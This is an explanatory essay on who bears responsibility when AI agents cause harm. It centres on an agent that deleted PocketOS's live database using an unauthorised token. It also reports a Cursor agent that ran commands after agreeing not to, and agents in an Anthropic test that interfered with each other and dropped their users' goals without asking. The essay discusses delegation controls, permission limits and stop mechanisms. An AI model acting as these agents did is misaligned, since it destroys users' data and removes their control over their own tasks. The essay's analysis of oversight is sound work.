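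Railway soon added a 48-hour delay to deletions through the API too. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, Tom's Hardware takes Railway's response as an admission that it was partly to blame. But Abdelwahab also stresses that nobody told the agent to delete anything.

Others put more of the blame on PocketOS. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames a decision to give the agent access to the live system, though Crane says nobody knowingly made that decision. A customer called sungkhum started a thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, in which one reply says that people should be fine if they don't leave such a key in a random file. The thread also includes a request for keys with narrower powers.

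These explanations are compatible, because the deletion required several failures at once. Railway was probably in the best position to prevent it. It already delayed deletions made through its website, and extending the delay to its API protected all its customers, whether an agent, a tired employee or a thief sent the instruction. PocketOS could have protected itself by moving one file, but this would not have protected Railway's other customers. Better training would make a model less likely to attempt such a deletion, but a provider like Railway cannot assume that every model its customers use is well trained.

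### Delegating authority but not responsibility

Under the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), commanders who delegate authority keep full responsibility for whatever their command "does or fails to do". The rule prevents them from escaping blame by passing on the hard decisions. Subordinates have their own responsibilities, so delegation adds people who must answer for the result. Swain and Pierce add that people can be responsible only for what they have the power and ability to do.

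The rule works well between PocketOS and its customers. The customers had paid the company to look after their bookings, so "the agent did it" would have been no excuse.

It works less well among the four companies. An army has a commander who can inspect everyone's work and replace them. Nobody had that authority over PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway together. Crane could not have added a delay to Railway's API, so under Swain and Pierce's condition he was not responsible for the lack of one. He was still responsible for relying on Railway without keeping another recent copy of his data.

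An employee who deleted the database could be fired or have to pay damages. An agent has no job or money to lose, so people or companies have to take the share of the blame an employee would have carried.

AB 316, a California law that took effect in January 2026, similarly bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously, according to *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026).

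### What a delegation should specify

Tomašev and two colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Intelligent AI Delegation* two months before the PocketOS incident. The paper gives deleting a database as an example of an irreversible action that needs stricter controls than, say, drafting an email. The researchers want any person or agent delegating a task to first consider how much depends on it, whether it can be undone, and how easily the result can be checked.

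The delegator should then specify the subordinate's role, the resources it may use, how often it must report and what evidence of its ability it must have. They should also agree on how to check the work and whether the subordinate must follow exact instructions or may set its own goals along the way. Tomašev and colleagues want these terms to protect the subordinate too, for example with compensation if the delegator cancels the task.

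They also propose that agents should delegate only work whose result someone can verify precisely. If a task is too hard to check, the delegator should keep dividing it until each part has a suitable test. This worked for Fermat's Last Theorem, where Lean could check each piece. Dividing the task would not help with designing a logo, because the smaller pieces have no right answer either. Checking only the result can miss harm done along the way. If the PocketOS agent had fixed the credential mismatch, a test of the staging environment might have passed while the live database was missing. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the steps as well as the result for important tasks.

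They would let short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip most of this, because arranging the delegation could take more effort than the task is worth. But the PocketOS task seemed to be one of these. The danger came from one action the agent chose while working, so assessing the task beforehand might not have revealed it. A limit on what the agent could do would have protected PocketOS even if everyone had misjudged the task.

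### Narrowing authority along a chain

When an agent delegates part of its work, Tomašev and colleagues want it to pass on only the permissions that part requires. Suppose a lead agent may read and change ten folders for a day. It might let a worker read two of them for an hour. The worker could then let another agent read one of those two for ten minutes, but not change anything. No agent could have more power than the one above it, however long the chain.

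One way to do this is with tokens that each holder can restrict further before passing them on. For risky systems, an agent would have permission only while it was needed, sometimes after a person approved it. If the agent started behaving suspiciously, software would cancel its permissions and any it had passed on.

Narrowing permissions at each step of delegation would not have been enough at PocketOS, because the agent used a token that no superior had given it. This approach works only if agents cannot find broader permissions elsewhere.

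### Who answers several handovers down

Suppose agent A gives a task to B, which gives part of it to C. A has no agreement with C and may be unable to inspect its work. In the framework, B must check C's work and send A a signed record along with the finished task. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C's. If C's mistake causes a loss, A holds B liable, and B can seek compensation from C.

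Sometimes B can check C's work directly, for example by running tests on code. When it can't, B might use an outside auditor, a mathematical proof that C ran the right program, or a panel of agents rewarded for agreeing with the majority. A signed record proves who approved the work, but the approval may still be wrong, as some approvals were in the first Fermat run.

In a long chain of delegation, the person at the top cannot reasonably audit every agent, so Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". These are agreed points where an agent must either accept liability for everything below it or stop and ask the person to renew its authority. An agent's acceptance is worth only as much as the company, insurance or deposit behind it, so the framework includes deposits that agents would lose if their work failed.

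The chain of agreements may also have gaps. In a case Srinivasan describes, one company's agent chooses another company's agent while working, and that agent calls a third. No person chose the combination, and the company that deployed the first agent may not know the others were involved. The harm could come from how the three interact, even if none was faulty alone. AB 316 stops each company from blaming the AI but does not settle which of them should pay. Srinivasan wants governments to require systems that make such chains traceable, so that courts can work out what each agent contributed.

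Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center suggest a simpler starting point, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. They compare AI systems to dogs in medieval English law, which held owners responsible for dangerous animals. An owner would be responsible for an AI agent even if the agent had distributed its work among thousands of others. This rule is easiest to apply when an agent has one clear owner.

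Tomašev and colleagues ran no experiments, so their framework is a set of untested proposals. Limited permissions and signed tokens are more likely to work because they come from ordinary computer security. There is much less reason to be confident in markets where agents bid for tasks, build reputations and settle disputes. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could improve its reputation by accepting only easy jobs.

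Common standards for agents also lack much of what the framework needs. MCP, which connects models to tools and data, has no built-in way to give an agent read-only access. Under A2A, a standard for agents that work with each other, a delegator accepts a task once it is marked complete and does not verify it further.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic tested what agents do when their users' orders conflict. Three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite one shared system in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to interfere with each other's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of the runs. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (the model PocketOS had used), most runs ended with one agent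 forcing the others out, or with no settlement. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents ended the conflict by holding a contest between the three versions. The losers gave up what their users had asked for, and the agents decided this without asking the users.

### Stopping an agent in time

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He wanted an authorised person to always be able to stop a model mid-task, as The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*.

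That power would have done little for Crane, who had nine seconds to act and did not know anything was wrong. The lawyer Matthias Artzt and the AI researcher John deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to prevent harm. Railway's new delay gives its customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, even if nobody was watching the agent at the time.

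The stop also has to work without the agent's cooperation. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user told an agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly admitted a critical bug. Cancelling an agent's permissions is more reliable than asking it to stop. However, stopping halfway can leave a system in a worse state than finishing or never starting. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents regularly save their progress in a standard form, so another agent can resume the work.

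Requiring approval for every step would produce so many requests that people would start to approve them automatically, so Tomašev and colleagues want agents to ask only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They also warn against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame for outcomes that person can't really control.

### When a group of agents is an agent

If many agents cause harm together, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one agent or person. The philosopher Christian List discussed this problem in an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A*. In his view, a group is itself an agent if it represents its surroundings, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not.

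By this test, PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway were each a group agent, but the four together were not, because they had no common goal. A team of AI agents with a common goal, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, could come closer to being a group agent.

List considers corporate law a possible template. A court can hold a company liable even if no employee or manager is personally at fault, which closes what he calls a responsibility gap. But a court can punish a company by taking its assets, and List asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose any legal personhood for AI. They argue that it would be unjustified and disastrous, and want humans to stay in control.

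Courts may not need to make AI a legal person to close the gap. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a proposal by the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who separate whether something is a person from who answers for its conduct. Courts already infer people's intentions from what they do, and attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. Under their proposal, a court could treat what a team of agents did as intentional and hold the company that deployed them liable.
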